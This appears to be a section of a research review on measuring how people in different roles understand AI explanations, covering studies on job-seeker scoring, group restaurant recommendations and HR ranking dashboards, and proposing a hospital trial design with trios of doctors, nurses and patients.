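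Sanchez and Yu say that contestability has traditionally covered how users understand, shape and challenge a model's decisions. To measure it, the hospital could plant an error in a record, such as an old reading, and count how many people in each role notice it, report it to someone who can act, and get it corrected. Suppose 60 of 100 patients notice the old reading, 30 report it to the right person and 12 get a new score. A better explanation might help with the first two steps, but the drop from 30 to 12 is probably due to a problem with the hospital's procedures.

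As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied these metrics to people in several roles. The Auckland operating-room study measured something close to interpretive alignment, but about how work is divided in surgery rather than about an AI explanation.

### Individuals and groups with 36 explanations

Researchers have watched people use explanations together, though. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 individuals with 31 people in eight groups of three to five. None of the participants had technical knowledge of AI. The system was a real algorithm for scoring Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work, which the public employment agency never put into live use.

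The explanation consisted of 36 questions with short answers, each printed on its own sheet. The questions covered the data, the system's details, its use and its context, at three levels of detail. Participants started with an overview and four basic sheets, and could ask for any of the others. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald: whether he could change the data about him, how the system would rate his chances, what support he would get and whether he could appeal.

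Adding up the published results for each person gives these totals:

| Participants | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 individuals | 38 of 48 | 79% |
| 16 domain experts, such as job counsellors, in four groups | 42 of 64 | 66% |
| 7 members of the public, in two groups | 13 of 28 | 46% |
| 8 job-seekers, in two groups | 12 of 32 | 38% |

Someone who guessed would get about 42 percent of the answers right. The job-seekers, whom such a system would score, did no better, and one of them compared the language to letters from a court. The average for everyone in groups, 54 percent, hides both the job-seekers' low scores and the result of one group of five, mostly job trainers, who got every answer right.

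Schmude and colleagues suggest that individuals did better than groups because they could concentrate. The individuals often calculated Harald's score exactly, while every group made an educated guess. But 11 of the 12 individuals had been to university, which was less common in the groups, and the individuals had five more minutes for the questions. Group members also influenced each other's answers, so the 31 people don't count as 31 separate results.

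Participants' ratings of their own understanding showed a different pattern. Of the 43 participants, 12 rated their understanding higher after the explanations, 11 rated it lower and 20 gave the same rating, although participants often told the interviewer that it had improved. Schmude and colleagues think that people had learned how much there was to know and so judged themselves by a higher standard. A changing standard makes before-and-after ratings hard to interpret, even when they come from the same person.

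Each group also decided whether the agency should use the system, and seven of the eight said no. In the group that said yes, one member said, "I say 'yes' but I'm leaning towards 'no'." One group of job-seekers said no, but three of its five members voted yes in private afterwards. A group's spoken decision can therefore hide disagreement among its members, so the hospital's test also needs to record each person's choice in private.

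The study recruited people in different roles but never mixed them within a group. No job-seeker discussed Harald's score with a counsellor, so the results can't show whether the same 36 explanations would give the two compatible mental models.

### Explaining a recommendation for a group

In Waterschoot and Tintarev's experiment, a group is the set of people a recommendation is for. The 271 participants worked alone, each judging restaurant recommendations for fictitious groups of five friends, one of whom had different tastes from the rest. The recommender combined the friends' ratings by one of three rules, picking the restaurant with the highest total, the highest minimum, or the most ratings above 3.

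The researchers randomly assigned each participant one rule and one type of explanation: none, a sentence, or a sentence with a bar chart. After six practice cases, participants answered two questions of each of the three types described above. The table shows the share they got right:

| Explanation | Predict an output | Change an output | Find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 52% | 82% |
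| Sentence | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Sentence and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

Neither explanation significantly improved participants' understanding, whether tested or self-reported. Participants who saw no explanation may have learned enough from the ratings and the practice cases. The researchers planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Scores differed far more between types of question than between explanations, which supports reporting each type separately. However, the questions about finding an error had only two possible answers, so they were easier to guess.

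Participants felt they understood less after they had tried the questions. Patients may therefore report more understanding if a hospital asks them right after they read the page than if it first has them answer questions about it.

The rule itself made a significant difference. People did better on the test with the lowest-rating rule than with the rule that counted ratings above 3, and felt that they understood the highest-total rule better than the counting rule. Simplifying a system may sometimes be more useful than explaining it. The experiment can't show whether the five friends would have understood the recommendation in compatible ways, because the friends were imaginary and every participant had the same role.

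### HR managers who felt better informed

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) found a wider gap between felt and actual understanding. They showed 410 human resources (HR) managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, and then a second version with one of three explanations. The explanation either listed the features that influenced the ranking, described what would change it, or gave the model's general criteria.

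The managers rated each version for qualities such as trustworthiness and comprehensibility. They also judged five factual statements about it, answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". All three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points, but the number of correct answers often fell. The table gives the averages without and with each explanation, by how the managers rated their own knowledge of AI:

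| Explanation | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| What would change the ranking | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

The general criteria significantly reduced correct answers at every level of knowledge but raised the overall rating from 2.85 to 3.11, so a company that collected only ratings would have kept this explanation.

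The one significant improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35 among managers who said they knew a lot about AI, is probably exaggerated. They scored unusually low on the plain dashboard, barely above the 1.67 expected from guessing, while the other two groups with high self-rated knowledge averaged about 2.4. From that baseline, the gain would be about 1.0 instead of 1.4, which is still large. These managers also did worse on the plain dashboard than managers who said they knew little about AI, so self-rated knowledge is a poor basis for deciding who gets the harder explanation.

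Everyone saw the plain version first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second score, though neither would easily account for such different results across the three explanations. The study shows that the same explanation can help some people in a role and harm others. All the participants were HR managers, so the study doesn't show how applicants would have interpreted the dashboard.

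### The missing experiment

Neither these studies nor the job recommender studies gave people in different roles the same explanation and then had them make a decision together. The most informative experiment would compare common, role-specific and layered explanations of one system, with no explanation as a baseline.

In the hospital, the researchers would recruit real doctors, nurses and patients and form trios with one person from each role. They would randomly assign each trio to one of these four conditions. Trios with no explanation would see only the score, and people with role-specific pages would see only their own.

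The same writers should produce all the versions from one list of facts and keep them about the same length. Otherwise, the layered explanation could perform better just because it contains more information. All four conditions should use the same practice cases, because people learn from those too.

The trial would then run as follows:

1. Each person reads alone, while software records which parts they open.
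2. They rate their understanding, answer the test questions and rate their understanding again.
3. The trio discusses eight cases. In each, the nurse, the doctor and the patient receive one fact that the others lack, and the right decision depends on combining them. The tool is wrong in some of the cases.
4. Each person privately records the decision they would have made, and answers a few of the test questions again.

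The record of what people open matters because people often avoid explanations, according to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026). They may expect bad news or believe that they already understand, and a frightened patient could do both. The main analysis should still include everyone who received an explanation, whether or not they read it, because an explanation that patients don't open hasn't worked.

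The study would measure how well people in each role do on a test of understanding, how much the roles agree, how accurate their shared beliefs are, and what share of their joint decisions are good. Auditors don't take part in consultations, so they could answer the individual questions and look for faulty scores in a separate test.

Such a trial would be large. If each trio decided one case, the researchers would need about 150 trios per condition, or 1,800 people in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in good decisions from 60 to 75 percent. If each trio decided eight cases, and its results on different cases were only modestly correlated (0.2), about 45 trios per condition, or 540 people in total, would be enough. Comparing every pair of conditions would take more people. The number of people needed may be one reason why nobody seems to have run such a trial.

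If the common page produced more agreement and better joint decisions than the separate pages, that would be direct evidence that the theory of shared mental models applies to explanations. If it produced more agreement but not better decisions, the hospital would have little reason to pursue agreement. If separate pages gave the best individual scores but the worst joint decisions, the choice would depend on whether the readers have to make decisions together.

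### Failures that good results can hide

Agreement can rise because everyone has learned the same mistake from a common page, so the researchers should count shared wrong answers separately. The possible answers should also include false beliefs that nobody wrote down, such as the idea that a test found heart damage, so that the researchers can detect them.

Explanations may also lead people to follow the tool more often without giving them better reason to. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as how often a person's decision matches the AI's when the AI is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more often, but mostly when it was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. *From Text to Trust*, however, found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy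 or reliance.

Reliance can also differ between roles. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that novices followed the AI more than others did. This made them more accurate overall, because the AI was right 80 percent of the time, but they also followed it more when it was wrong. Similarly, if the score is usually right, a patient who always accepts it could seem to be using it well. The hospital can check by having people choose before and after they see the score, then counting how often people in each role switch to a wrong answer.

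Finally, one role may gain at another's expense. Dhar and colleagues point out that designing an explanation involves deciding who gets to understand a system. The results can be uneven even when each role has its own text. When Musicco and colleagues collected ratings of their role-specific texts, clinicians rated theirs 4.1 out of 5 for trust and 4.3 for usefulness, while patients rated theirs 3.0 and 3.5. The test was too small to show why the ratings differed.

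An explanation can also shift work from one person to another. A shorter page might save the doctor two minutes but leave the nurse to spend five answering the patient's questions. The researchers should record the time spent in every role and decide before the trial how large a loss they would accept in any one role. They might, for example, reject an explanation that lowers patients' tested understanding by more than five percentage points compared with no explanation, however much it helps the doctors.
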